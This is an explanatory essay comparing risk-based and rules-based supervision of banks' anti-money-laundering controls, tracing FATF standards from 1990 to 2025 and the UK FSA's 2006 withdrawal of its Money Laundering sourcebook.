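# Risk-based and rules-based supervision of banks' financial crime controls

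## What banks must check, and two ways of telling them to do it

Under anti-money laundering (AML) rules, governments require banks and other firms to detect, report and keep out criminal money, which launderers try to pass off as honest income. The same rules usually cover the financing of terrorism. Governments can impose these duties in two ways. Under rules-based compliance, the authority fixes in advance what a bank must check, and the bank complies by checking it. Under the risk-based approach, the bank must judge how likely a customer is to bring in criminal money and match its effort to that judgement. Supervisors are the public authorities and professional bodies that inspect firms and can sanction them. They face a similar choice between inspecting every bank alike and concentrating on the banks that worry them most.

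Lawmakers in much of the world have moved from rules-based towards risk-based supervision. Critics say the move has left banks filling in forms, inspectors contradicting one another and honest people without accounts.

### Customer due diligence

Governments enlist banks to help fight financial crime because banks hold information that the police lack. A fraudster or drug dealer with more cash than they can spend without attracting attention will eventually want an account, and the bank that provides it can see the payments as they happen.

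The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global standard. In its Recommendations, FATF (2012) divides customer due diligence into four steps. Countries should require banks to take these steps when they open an account, when a customer without an account makes a single transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, and whenever a bank suspects money laundering or doubts the identity data it already holds.

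The bank begins by identifying the customer and then verifying her identity. The customer identifies herself by giving her name, and the bank verifies it by checking it against documents or data from a reliable, independent source. FATF does not require a passport or any other particular document.

The bank must next identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. Companies can own other companies, and the launderer's name seldom appears on the application form, so FATF requires banks to follow a sequence of steps. The bank first looks for people with a controlling ownership interest, which a country may define by a threshold such as 25% of the shares. If nobody holds such an interest, or if the bank doubts that the holder is in control, it looks for whoever controls the company by other means. The bank records the senior managing official only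 if that search also fails. Banks may skip these steps when the company is listed on a stock exchange whose disclosure rules make ownership transparent.

The bank must then understand what the account is for, because otherwise it could not tell normal use from abnormal. A grocer's account, for example, will look quite different from a property developer's. In the last step, monitoring, the bank compares the payments with what it knows of the customer and, where necessary, finds out where the money came from.

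A bank that cannot complete these steps must turn the customer away or close the account, and must consider reporting its suspicions to the financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives such reports. However, a bank that already suspects laundering and believes that further questions would alert the customer may stop asking and file the report. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report.

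Banks must apply all four steps to every customer, but the customer's risk determines how far they take each one. For lower-risk customers, a bank may use simplified due diligence. For example, it might verify the customer's identity only once payments pass a set amount, update its records less often, or monitor the account less closely. Higher-risk customers require enhanced due diligence. The bank might ask for the source of the customer's wealth and the reasons for particular payments, require a senior manager's approval, or insist that the first payment come from an account in the customer's name at another bank with similar checks. A bank can also combine levels, with ordinary checks when the account is opened and enhanced monitoring afterwards. Once a bank suspects laundering, it may not use simplified due diligence.

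Some duties apply regardless of risk. FATF calls for a ban on anonymous accounts and for extra checks on every foreign politician and senior official. It is equally strict about freezing the assets of people under United Nations sanctions. Even the document that did most to spread the risk-based approach therefore sets fixed rules that limit it.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists describe this choice as one between rules and standards. A rule is a command whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, such as a speed limit. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", is a command whose content is decided afterwards by whoever judges what a person did. For banks, "Open no account without a passport" is a rule, and "Take reasonable measures to satisfy yourself who the customer is" is a standard.

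The best-known economic analysis of the choice is *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992). Kaplow points out that rules typically take more effort to write, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because everyone subject to them has to work out what they require, and the adjudicator has to do it again later.

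A little algebra shows when each is cheaper. Let *R* and *S* be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and let *r* and *s* be the costs of applying each of them to one case. With *n* cases, the rule is cheaper in total when

*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, that is, when *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule on identity documents costs a million euros more to draft than a standard and saves two euros of staff time per account. The savings cover the extra drafting cost after 500,000 accounts. Banks in a large country open far more than that, so rules seem well suited to ordinary personal accounts. Drafting a rule for a family trust with assets in four jurisdictions would be a waste, because it would apply to few cases.

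Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires, which is another point in favour of rules. But rules cover some conduct they should leave alone and miss some they should cover.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also separates how detailed a law is from when its content becomes fixed, two things that debates about banking regularly confuse. A rule can therefore be very detailed, and a standard can be crude. FATF, for example, suggests that a life insurance policy with an annual premium below 1,000 dollars or euros may be low risk. If a country enacted that figure as a rule, its insurers would apply lighter checks to small policies without exercising any judgement, yet the rule would still be sensitive to risk. The difference between the two regimes is therefore who assesses the risk, and when. Under a rules-based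 regime the authority does so beforehand, while under a risk-based regime the bank does so when it deals with the customer, and a supervisor reviews the decision later.

A supervisor often reviews a bank's decision because the money has already been linked to crime, and a decision that was reasonable at the time can then look careless. One remedy is a safe harbour, a stated set of steps that protects a bank from sanction if it has taken them. Unlike with a rule, a bank may depart from these steps without breaking the law, but it then loses the guaranteed protection and has to defend its judgement. The danger is that cautious banks will never depart from the steps, which would make the safe harbour a rule in practice.

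### The bank's customers and the supervisor's banks

Held and Noone's *Bank Culture and the Official Sector* quotes the Federal Reserve's distinction between regulation, which means writing the rules, and supervision, which means monitoring and examining firms to see that they follow them. The risk-based approach can apply to either, since a bank can sort its customers by risk and a supervisor can sort its banks the same way. FATF expects banks to assess the risks from their customers, countries, products and delivery channels. It separately expects supervisors to review those assessments, and the controls built on them, when overseeing each bank.

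Supervision can be risk-based when the rules for banks are not, and the reverse is also possible. If a country's law prescribes the same documents for every customer, a supervisor with forty inspectors may well still send thirty of them to the few banks that serve offshore companies. That is risk-based supervision of rules-based compliance. In another country, the law might let banks vary their checks, while inspectors visit every bank at the same interval with the same questionnaire and mark down any file that lacks a copy of a passport. Banks there will copy every passport, even though the law gives them discretion. This second arrangement is worse, because banks bear the expense of assessing risk and gain nothing by acting on the result.

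Supervisors have found their half of the approach hard. *International standards for Risk-Based supervision*, a World Bank text, summarises the evaluations of 119 jurisdictions published by November 2021. Among FATF's own members, 87% had a legal framework for supervising financial institutions that evaluators rated compliant or largely compliant, but only 17% achieved "substantial" effectiveness in practice. Across all 119 jurisdictions the number was 11, and none earned the top rating. These results show that a country can adopt the right laws well before its inspectors work as those laws describe. They do not prove that the sorting of banks by risk was what failed, because the effectiveness rating also covers licensing and sanctions.

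### Three customers

A hypothetical example shows how the regimes differ when a customer opens an account. One country has a fixed list of documents that the bank must see. For a personal account, these are a passport or driving licence and a recent utility bill. For a company account, they are the certificate of incorporation and identity documents for the directors and anyone who owns more than 25% of the company. A second country has adopted FATF's risk-based duty and lets the bank choose what evidence to collect.

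An 81-year-old woman wants an account for her state pension. She has never held a passport and gave up driving years ago. In the first country the bank must refuse her, even though she may pose very little risk. In the second, the bank may accept other reliable evidence, perhaps a letter from the pension office together with an entry in a public register, and may monitor the account lightly because it receives only one modest payment a month. FATF's June 2025 guidance on financial inclusion describes a real precedent for this kind of substitution, in which the Swedish Bankers Association and the country's migration agency set up an online process for confirming the identity of asylum seekers who want an account. The risk-based bank can still make mistakes. It may accept the letter from an impostor who stole it, or refuse the woman because no manager wants to approve an unusual application.

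The second customer is a student who arrived from abroad last week. He has a passport but no utility bill, since he lives in a university residence. Under the fixed list, he can't open an account until he finds one. Once he does, the bank has no reason to ask him anything more, even if he comes from a country with serious corruption and expects large transfers. A bank in the second country has to judge how risky he is. FATF's examples of higher risk include non-resident customers, and a bank might put a new arrival in that group. But FATF also says that its examples are not mandatory and that a bank should weigh all the relevant factors before settling on a level of risk. Here those include an obvious purpose, a known university and predictable payments for fees and rent. The bank would be wrong to demand proof of his parents' wealth just because he is non-resident, but it should still watch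 the account closely enough to notice if, in the spring, strangers are paying money in and he is passing it on.

The last customer is a trading company whose two directors are nominees, meaning that they act on somebody else's instructions. Such arrangements can be lawful, but they also make it easy to hide who controls a company. Five shareholders own 20% each. The company satisfies the fixed list because its certificate is genuine, its directors have passports, and no shareholder crosses 25%. The bank therefore opens the account without learning anything about who runs the business. Under the risk-based duty, the bank should doubt that the papers reveal the person in charge and should ask who instructs the directors, where the money comes from and why the company needs this structure. If it gets no satisfactory answer, it must refuse the account. A bank under this duty can still be deceived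 by an owner who lies convincingly, and it could miss the warning sign if it used FATF's list of higher-risk examples as a checklist. That list includes nominee shareholders but not nominee directors, although FATF added a definition covering both to its glossary in 2022.

An inspector who arrives two years later has a very different job in each country.

| Customer | What an inspector can confirm under the fixed list | What an inspector must judge under the risk-based duty |
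|---|---|---|
| Pensioner | She had neither of the accepted identity documents, so refusal was correct | Whether the substitute evidence was reliable and independent enough |
| Student | The passport and the bill were valid on the day | Whether the bank formed a sensible expectation of his payments and acted when they departed from it |
| Company | The certificate, the directors' documents and the list of shareholders are complete | Whether the bank had good grounds to believe it had found the person in control |

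Two competent inspectors will agree on nearly everything in the middle column but may well disagree about the right-hand one. Neither column shows whether a bank has wrongly refused customers. An inspector who samples open accounts can find customers the bank should not have accepted, because their files remain, but will never find a pensioner it turned away. She has no account to sample, and wrongful refusals usually leave no file.

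### What speaks for each method

The main advantage of rules is certainty. A bank with a fixed list knows what it must do, can train new staff quickly and can prove afterwards that it complied. Small banks gain most, since they cannot afford a department of analysts. Rules also mean that two customers with the same papers get the same answer, whatever the clerk thinks of their accent or nationality. And they make inspection easier for a supervisor with hundreds of firms and few staff. FATF concedes part of the case for rules. It says that the discretion in the risk-based approach suits sectors with more capacity and experience in AML work, which implies that it suits others less.

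But the same demand is much harder for people without passports to meet. About 1.4 billion people have no bank account, according to FATF (2025). FATF's president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said that most people shut out of financial services lack formal papers or cannot afford the service, and are not higher risk. Demanding a passport from all of them excludes many people while adding very little safety.

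The main argument for risk-based duties is therefore that they let banks match their checks to the risk. Staff time saved on the pensioner can go to the company with nominee directors. Banks can also offer high-risk customers something between full service and refusal. In Singapore, the Monetary Authority works with retail banks to offer limited accounts, under closer monitoring, to people such as former offenders in serious financial crime.

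Adaptability also matters, because fixed lists become outdated. For years FATF listed dealings without a face-to-face meeting as an example of higher risk. In February 2025 it narrowed the example to cases where the bank has taken no suitable precautions, reasoning that remote business had become standard in many countries and that digital identity systems may reduce the risk. A bank with discretion could have made this adjustment sooner.

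Finally, launderers can read a published list too. Anyone who knows that the threshold is 25% can arrange to hold 24%, but it is harder to prepare for a bank that chooses its own questions. This advantage lasts only while banks exercise separate judgement. If they all settle on the same questions, launderers will soon learn them.

Discretion is therefore worth the uncertainty it creates if banks can, in practice, tell risky customers from safe ones and act on the difference. Otherwise, the authority might as well write the list of checks itself.

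### Three alleged failures

The critics make three claims, and each needs to be defined precisely enough that evidence could contradict it. Each also needs to be tested by comparing risk-based regimes with fixed lists. Fixed lists have faults too, so finding a fault in a risk-based regime does not show that the change of method caused it.

Tick-box compliance means completing and documenting required steps without using them to judge or reduce risk. The test is whether a bank acts differently when the risk changes but the paperwork doesn't, not how thick its files are. If two companies present equally good documents but one shows strong signs of hiding its owner, a bank that treats them identically is ticking boxes. So is a bank that records a customer's expected income and never compares it with the payments. A bank can follow a fixed list without ticking boxes, as when a clerk examines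 a passport and spots a forgery. Supervisors can tick boxes too, and FATF issued guidance in 2021 to move them away from doing so.

Supervisory expectations are inconsistent when supervisors, or inspectors within one supervisor, reach different verdicts on the same facts. The cleanest test would be to give several inspectors an identical file and compare their findings. Failing that, a researcher can compare the penalties that different supervisors impose, but only after allowing for differences between the firms they oversee. The risk-based approach requires a supervisor to demand more from a bank with many offshore companies as customers than from a village savings bank, so differences in treatment matter here only when a bank cannot predict them from its own risks.

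Defensive compliance means checking, reporting or refusing more than the assessed risk warrants, as protection against later blame. A bank that rates a customer as low risk and still demands proof of wealth is doing more than its own assessment supports. The motive is harder to establish than the excess. A bank may turn away a poor customer simply because the account would lose money, which is a commercial decision even if the rejection letter mentions financial crime. One sign of a defensive motive would be banks becoming stricter after a competitor's heavy fine although their customers have not changed.

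FATF attributes some of this excess instead to banks' incomplete understanding of the risks. Since February 2025 it has asked supervisors to examine how banks mitigate risk, in order to prevent this kind of overcompliance. A bank that refuses the pensioner because it has misjudged her should open her account once somebody explains that she is low risk. But a bank that refuses her defensively already knows this, and will open the account only when it believes the supervisor will not punish it for doing so.

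## The global standard from 1990 to 2025

FATF has only recently begun to worry that banks do too much. Its member governments set it up in 1989 out of concern about drug traffickers' use of banks, and the forty Recommendations it drew up the following year did not include a requirement to assess risk. Banks had to refuse anonymous accounts, identify clients from an official or other reliable document, keep records for at least five years and look closely at large or unusual transactions with no apparent lawful purpose. Countries could either permit or require banks to report suspicions that money came from crime. Apart from the duty to notice unusual transactions, these were rules that applied equally to all customers, whether pensioners or offshore trusts.

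The first changes to the standard broadened the range of crimes it covered but kept its method. FATF extended the Recommendations well beyond drug money in 1996, and in October 2001 it expanded its mandate to include terrorist financing.

### How risk entered the text

In 2003 FATF expanded identification into the four steps of customer due diligence and let banks decide how far to take each step according to the type of customer, relationship or transaction. Higher-risk categories required enhanced checks. Countries could choose whether to allow simplified checks, which FATF justified by noting that some risks were lower, some customers' details were already public, and other controls sometimes served the same purpose. Its examples were mostly listed companies, government bodies and other regulated financial firms, and hardly touched on the poor customers without identity documents who dominate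 the debate today.

Four years later FATF published guidance on how to do this, developed with representatives of the banking and securities industries. A bank following it would classify its business by country, customer, and product or service, decide how much weight to give each, and set its checks accordingly. FATF argued that giving everyone equal attention tends to produce box-ticking, because banks focus on satisfying inspectors instead of catching launderers. Supervisors were to accept that a well-reasoned system would sometimes miss a launderer, and that two sound banks might do things differently. Banks had good reason to want these assurances in writing, but the guidance was not binding and listed no steps that would give a bank a safe harbour.

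The 2012 Recommendations made the risk-based approach, which had been optional, mandatory. FATF's own list shows no 2003 equivalent for Recommendation 1, on assessing risk. Every country now had to assess its money-laundering risks, put an authority or other mechanism in charge of the work, and allocate resources according to what it found. It also had to require banks to assess their own risks. FATF reasoned that countries could then adopt more flexible measures and target their resources better. At the same time, it toughened the requirements for higher risks, so the revision did not loosen the standard overall. European Union directives then brought these requirements into member states' law.

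Supervisors waited longer for detailed instructions. In FATF's *Effective Supervision and Enforcement by AML/CFT Supervisors of the Financial Sector* (2015), one test of a good supervisor is whether it can show that its actions affect how well firms comply, which is much harder than counting inspections.

FATF gave fuller advice in March 2021 in its *Guidance on Risk-Based Supervision* (2021), which recommends that supervisors begin by writing their own risk assessments. The section *What is the scope and purpose of supervisory risk assessments?* (2021) says an assessment should cover threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and that the supervisor should use it to decide how much attention to give each sector and firm. A supervisor that had visited every bank once in three years would therefore need to visit some more often and others less often, and record its reasons for both. The Gambling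 Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, reports that FATF favours this approach partly because it burdens lower-risk businesses less and so helps people at the edge of the financial system.

In February 2025 FATF changed its standard to support financial inclusion. Countries that identified lower risks had previously been free to choose whether to permit simplified measures. FATF now requires them to allow and encourage such measures, and requires banks to consider varying their measures with the type and level of risk. After a consultation that drew more than 140 responses, it also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout the standard, and defined a proportionate measure as one that corresponds to the identified risk and effectively mitigates it. The new word probably matters less than the new duty to allow and encourage simplified measures, since a willing bank could have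 read "commensurate" in the same way. FATF hoped the changes would give banks the confidence to use lighter checks. It had already issued guidance on the subject. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025) dates the first paper on financial inclusion to 2011, with revisions in 2013 and 2017.

### How the assessments should connect

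Under the current text, a country's risk assessment should inform each bank's own assessment, which should in turn inform the risk rating the bank gives each customer. If a country finds that criminals are moving money through exports of used cars, it can order banks to apply enhanced checks to the trade, or it can pass on the finding and require them to build it into their own assessments. A bank with three hundred car dealers as customers then works out its exposure by looking at how many of them export, where they export to, and how many pay in cash. It records this because it must be able to show a supervisor the basis of its assessment. When a new dealer applies, the bank considers that dealer's circumstances. A dealer who sells to local families may need only ordinary checks, while one who ships cars to a string of newly founded companies abroad will need enhanced ones.

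Information should also travel back to the government. Banks report their suspicions to the financial intelligence unit, supervisors learn from inspections which controls fail, and the next national assessment draws on both. But if banks watch car dealers more closely than florists because the government has called car dealers risky, they will report more car dealers, and the next assessment will seem to confirm the government's view.

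The national assessment also has to be specific enough for a bank to use. FATF (2022), in a report on how well countries apply its standards, examined 59 national evaluations and found that more than two-thirds of countries named drug trafficking as a major source of criminal money. Corruption, fraud and tax crime came next. Naming the crime does little to help a bank, because traffickers don't disclose it when they apply for an account. The bank needs to know which businesses, payment patterns or regions they use.

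### What stays fixed

Some duties apply regardless of these assessments. Banks must observe the bans and asset freezes, keep records, send details of payer and payee with wire transfers, and report suspicions of crime even about customers they have rated as low risk. They must also make prescribed enquiries before holding an account for a foreign bank. *Recommendation 1*, published by FATF's Caribbean sister body, CFATF, reprints FATF's pre-2025 wording. It sets out the general principle that where FATF itself identifies an activity as higher risk and requires special measures, banks must apply all of them and may vary only their extent.

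As a result, the standard lists cases in which a bank must do more, whatever its own assessment of the risk, but has no matching list of cases in which it must do less.

### Who has to prove what

Under the 2012 text, a bank did not have to justify applying the full set of checks to accounts that receive a state pension and little else, but lighter checks required evidence of lower risk. A country could approve lighter checks for the whole category only if it had identified a lower risk and the approval was consistent with its national risk assessment. It could instead leave the choice to banks, but this still required an adequate analysis of the risk. A country could exempt an activity from a Recommendation altogether only if the risk was proven to be low, and only in strictly limited circumstances.

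Low risk is hard to prove. The obvious evidence that pensioners are low-risk, for example, is that the police have caught very few of them laundering money, but the police would also catch very few if they never looked. Light monitoring makes the problem worse because it produces less of the information needed to show that it is justified.

The bank's incentives can be put as a small calculation. Let *s* be what it saves on an account by checking lightly, *p* the added chance that somebody will later blame it for having done so, and *L* the cost of that blame in lawyers, remedial work and fines. The lighter check pays only if

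*s* > *pL*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the saving is 20 euros, the added chance of blame is one in 10,000 and the cost of blame is 300,000 euros. The expected cost of blame is then 30 euros, which is more than the saving, so the bank does the full check. Because *p* measures blame and not crime, a full check that would have caught nothing still protects the bank by making the file look complete. For society, the benefit of the heavier check is the laundering it prevents, and the drawbacks include the trouble it gives honest customers. Where the heavier check prevents no laundering, society should prefer the lighter one, even if the bank fears blame.

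Countries are in a similar position. FATF judges them through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other governments review a country's laws and practice. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* requires the assessed country to demonstrate that its system works. Under the procedures that FATF described in 2022, a country that scored badly on three of six core Recommendations could face special review and eventually a public warning. The six cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer due diligence, record keeping and the reporting of suspicions, but do not include Recommendation 1. FATF could also open a review because of widespread low marks or a nomination by a member, but none of these triggers took account of honest customers whom banks had turned away. A finance ministry that fears a public warning therefore has much more reason to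 press its supervisors about missing checks than about unnecessary ones.

The 2025 revision reduces this burden but does not remove it. A country must now encourage simplified measures, but only where it has found the risk to be lower. A bank must consider varying its checks but may decide not to. The instruction to supervisors to guard against overcompliance may prove more useful, because it creates some chance that a bank will be criticised for heavy checks, which the bank can weigh against the chance of criticism for light ones. It is unclear whether many inspectors will criticise a bank for asking a low-risk customer, such as a pensioner, too many questions.

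### How countries and banks apply the standard

Ten months after the revision, the Basel Institute on Governance's *Streamlining the risk-based approach to anti-money laundering compliance* (2025) reported that application was still uneven. Governments and banks put most of their effort into identifying high-risk clients, products and countries, and gave little thought to what should count as lower risk. Most of the national assessments the institute examined did not distinguish "low" risk, for which FATF may permit exemptions, from "lower" risk, for which it permits simplified checks. Malaysia's assessment sorts risks into four bands, but the American one describes them in prose without assigning categories. The institute also found that banks often hesitate to use simplified measures because they fear supervisors will not accept them, as the calculation above would predict.

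This evidence is only suggestive. The institute reviewed "several" recent national assessments and talked to experts in government and industry. It did not count how often banks use simplified checks, and it gives no figures for the fear it describes. It also sells subscriptions to a country risk index, which it recommends as part of the remedy. In the revised index, countries scoring below 4.70 count as lower risk and those above 6.08 as higher risk. The boundaries are set with Jenks natural breaks, a statistical method for finding clusters in data. The classes are therefore relative, and a country may count as lower risk partly because others are worse. A bank that simply applied the cut-off to every customer from such a country would still be following a fixed rule rather than assessing each customer's risk.

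FATF's 2022 report compiles the ratings of the 120 jurisdictions, out of 205, whose evaluations had been published by December 2021. Evaluators give each country 40 ratings for its laws and institutions, which FATF calls technical compliance, and 11 for effectiveness. On average, countries had satisfactory ratings on 76% of the legal requirements but on only about a fifth of the effectiveness goals. Only 10% supervised effectively, and the World Bank found a similar share in nearly the same set of evaluations. Firms' preventive measures were rated low or moderate in 97% of countries, and none of the other countries was a FATF member.

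FATF's staff read 59 of the evaluations closely. About 60% of the supervisors of financial institutions understood the risks well or very well, but only 17% applied a risk-based approach to a large extent, and another 42% did so to some extent. Among supervisors of lawyers, estate agents and other non-financial businesses, just 3% applied one to a large extent. Financial supervisors often understood the risks but did not arrange their inspections accordingly, which suggests that ignorance is not their main obstacle. FATF blames the slow change from rule-based habits and asks for training, staff and a different supervisory culture. Fear of criticism would produce the same gap between understanding and practice, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

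More than 90% of the 59 countries had assessed their risks by the time the evaluators arrived. But for over half of them it was their first assessment, and nearly two-thirds had finished it within the preceding year, so banks and supervisors had little time to use it. This timing suggests that some governments assessed their risks because the evaluators were coming. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws, and that firms take the same approach to their checks.

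The 97% covers estate agents, lawyers and jewellers as well as banks, and banks do better than the rest. In 72% of the countries examined closely, banks reported suspicions in line with the country's risks, while lawyers and notaries did so in only 6%. The close reading also gives rich countries too much weight, because FATF members supplied 29 of the 59 evaluations but make up less than a third of the 120. The 17% may therefore make the world as a whole look better than it is. The contrast between good laws and poor practice is partly a product of the method. FATF updated the legal marks as countries amended their laws after the evaluation, but it left the effectiveness marks unchanged. For Recommendation 1, these updates raised the share of countries with satisfactory laws from just over 50% to 75%. Practice may have improved as well, but the figures would not reflect it.

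### Crime prevented

Even perfect FATF ratings would not show that money laundering had fallen. *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, an article that compares FATF's method with research on policy outcomes, finds that FATF labels activities, such as inspections, and outputs, such as suspicious transaction reports, as "outcomes". No FATF rating measures the outcome that matters, which is whether fewer people traffic drugs or steal public money because they cannot enjoy the proceeds. Measuring it would be hard because there is no credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, worldwide or in any single country.

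In *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations*, Federici uses the reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico to argue that evaluators treat weaknesses in a country's government and institutions as background when those weaknesses help cause the result. If he is right, a low rating may reflect the state of a country's courts more than how its banks sort their customers.

*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) finds no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Mirko Nazzari, a political scientist at the University of Sassari, and Peter Reuter, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, blame governments that promoted the system but declined to adopt important parts of it, large banks that repeatedly broke the rules, and inadequate supervision. They analysed financial documents and news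 articles, according to the University of Maryland's article about the work, *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* (Maryland Today). The article puts banks' spending on controls at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and the share of criminal money recovered at under 5%. Reuter calls the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched".

The recovery figure can only be rough, because it depends on the unknown total. The review's evidence on punishment is firmer. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025) reports the review's findings that virtually every large American and western European bank has paid a fine for AML violations, often running to billions of dollars, and that many of the cases involved the board of directors. The review also found that fines have had, if anything, a positive effect on banks'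 share prices, so investors do not seem to regard a fine as a disaster. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of punishment makes banks over-careful, though a compliance officer who may lose her job over a bad file has more to fear than a shareholder does.

Some banks are both careless and heavy-handed. Maryland Today describes a retired woman whose account received a suspicious 10,000-dollar cheque. She was a victim of identity theft, but her bank closed the account and called her a criminal. No other bank in Maryland would accept her as a customer, and for a time she could not access her social security payments. She needed 16 months and a lawyer to clear her name. One case does not show how often this happens, but FATF's ratings are poorly suited to detecting this sort of harm.

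Nazzari and Reuter find one clear benefit. Evidence from the United States shows that reports from banks, casinos and other firms frequently help investigators pursuing drug traffickers, people smugglers and others with large sums to hide. The reports add details or corroborate what the police already have. But reports can help investigators without deterring anyone, so the number of cases helped does not measure how many crimes the system prevented.

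The review is less useful for choosing between rules and risk than its verdict might suggest, because it covers the whole system since 1989, including the years before FATF let banks vary their checks. Laundering did not visibly fall under the uniform duties of the 1990s either, so the lack of a decline since then is not by itself evidence against the risk-based approach.

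## The United Kingdom: detailed rules withdrawn, many supervisors

The United Kingdom adopted the risk-based approach six years before FATF made it compulsory. On 31 August 2006 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised banks, insurers and investment firms, revoked its entire Money Laundering sourcebook. It replaced the sourcebook with a few pages of general duties and left the detail to guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, an industry body.

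### What the sourcebook had required

The revoked text is still online in the PRA Rulebook's *ML Money Laundering*. Every bank had to appoint a money laundering reporting officer, who received suspicions from staff and decided which to pass on to the authorities. The FSA expected the bank to commission a report from this officer every year and to train nearly all relevant staff in any 24-month period. The bank had to keep evidence of a customer's identity for five years after the customer left.

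Unless it had grounds for suspicion, a firm could skip the identity check on a one-off transaction below 15,000 euros, or on a long-term insurance policy costing no more than 1,000 euros a year. Britain had therefore already written into its rules much the same insurance threshold that FATF gives as an example of lower risk.

The central duty was much looser. A bank had to take "reasonable steps" to find out who its client was by obtaining "sufficient evidence" of identity, which in Kaplow's terms is a standard. If a customer could not reasonably be expected to have detailed documents, the FSA let the bank accept a letter from somebody in a position of responsibility who knew her, such as a doctor, teacher or hostel manager. An elderly woman with no passport or driving licence could have opened her pension account this way.

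Another part of the old handbook, reproduced in the PRA Rulebook's *Money Laundering*, describes the FSA's rules as "high level" and refers firms to the steering group's notes for help with identifying customers. So the reform was a smaller change than its reputation suggests. The FSA withdrew detailed rules on training, reporting and records, but it had always left the details of customer identification to the industry.

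### Why the FSA withdrew it

One complaint was that the sourcebook overlapped with both legislation and the steering group's guidance, as Mondaq's *Review of the FSA Handbook* explains. A bank's lawyers had to read three texts on the same subject and check that one procedure satisfied them all. The FSA also argued, when it proposed the change in July 2005, that senior managers should take responsibility for their controls instead of treating the work as meeting detailed requirements.

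The FSA confirmed the decision in a January 2006 press release, reprinted by Mondo Visione as *UK's Financial Services Authority To Streamline Money Laundering Rules For Firms* (2006). It reported overwhelming support from the industry, which expected to save money, and from other respondents. Philip Robinson, who led the FSA's work on financial crime, denied that it was "going soft on money laundering" and predicted that firms would move resources to where they made the most difference.

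The FSA's *Money Laundering Provisions Instrument 2006* (2006) contains the replacement. It required a firm to have systems that enabled it to "identify, assess, monitor and manage money laundering risk", in proportion to the nature, scale and complexity of its business. The firm had to assess regularly whether those systems were adequate, and make a director or senior manager responsible for them. It still had to have a reporting officer. For six months a firm could comply with either the old text or the new one. Firms still had to obey the Money Laundering Regulations, which were government legislation that the FSA had no power to withdraw. The Treasury's next version, in force from December 2007, wrote the risk-based approach into law.

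The FSA soon examined how firms had used their freedom. For its *Review of firms' implementation of a risk-based approach to anti-money laundering (AML)* (2008), it visited 43 firms of all sizes and surveyed about 90 small ones. One large retail bank had started asking new customers for one identity document instead of two. The bank estimated the gain at £10 million a year and moved staff to monitoring commercial customers' payments, the sort of shift Robinson had predicted.

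But this was one bank's estimate of its own success. Another large bank considered the same choice but kept asking for two documents, partly to prevent fraud and partly so that it could sell customers other products later without asking for more documents. Medium-sized and small firms generally kept asking for two as well. Large firms told the FSA that they had needed to change very little because they were already used to assessing risk.

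Some firms used judgement in ways a fixed list would not have prompted. The reporting officer at a large investment bank had 3,500 high-risk clients, too many to watch closely, so he picked the hundred that worried him most and had their accounts reviewed every month. Other firms saw risk assessment as a one-off task, or had not thought about when to repeat it.

### A case for the old rules

The sourcebook, unlike the new duties, set "evidential provisions" alongside some of its rules, describing a way of complying. A bank that trained substantially all its relevant staff within 24 months could rely on this as tending to show that it had met its duty to train them, and the FSA could rely on a failure to do so as tending to show a breach. These provisions were weaker than a safe harbour, because they affected the evidence without settling the case, but a small bank could see from them what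 would probably be enough. The 2006 text says only that training should be "appropriate".

Similarly, a nervous clerk could cite the old list of doctors, teachers and hostel managers to justify accepting a letter from one of them. Under the new text, firms should make sure that their procedures do not "unreasonably deny access" to people without detailed evidence of identity. That is a sensible aim, but the clerk now has to rely on the bank's own procedures or the industry's guidance for reassurance.

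In *What Has Happened to the Risk Based Approach?* (2018), the consultancy Kroll describes what can happen without such reassurance. It observes that people may judge the same risk differently, which becomes a serious problem when one of them is a regulator with the power to punish. Kroll says it has seen firms respond by following rigid procedures so closely that they miss obvious dangers, and by withdrawing from entire countries. It offers no figures and sells compliance advice to the firms it describes, but its complaint is still a good argument for rules.

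The old sourcebook would have helped only a little, though, because it was most precise about training intervals and record-keeping, where banks and inspectors had little to disagree about. Deciding whether to believe a foreign minister's explanation of his wealth already required judgement before 2006.

### How guidance becomes a checklist

The steering group's guidance is not law. Under the 2006 text, the FSA "will have regard to" whether a firm has followed the guidance when deciding whether it has broken the rules. Criminal courts also had to consider whether an accused firm had followed relevant guidance that the Treasury had approved. None of this was new, since the FSA had consulted the guidance in the same way under the sourcebook. The guidance became more important mainly because the FSA had withdrawn the sourcebook.

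In its 2008 review the FSA went further, saying that firms that did not follow the guidance would "need to demonstrate that their alternative approach is as effective". That is hard to prove, just as it is hard to prove that a risk is low. A legal note published by Mondaq told readers that the FSA's rules "required" firms to follow the relevant provisions. This was stronger than anything the FSA had written, but a cautious compliance officer would have lost little by treating the provisions as mandatory.

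The firms' behaviour in 2008 fits this account. Most of the medium-sized firms that had made changes did so after what they called a gap analysis, in which they compared their procedures with the guidance and fixed the differences. This is a reasonable way to find omissions, but it treats the guidance as a checklist and starts from the risks described there rather than from the firm's own customers. Banks offering basic accounts used lists for exceptions too, giving staff a longer list of acceptable documents for customers who lacked the usual ones. The FSA thought these lists covered the vast majority of situations, so a checklist can help poor customers if it includes enough alternatives.

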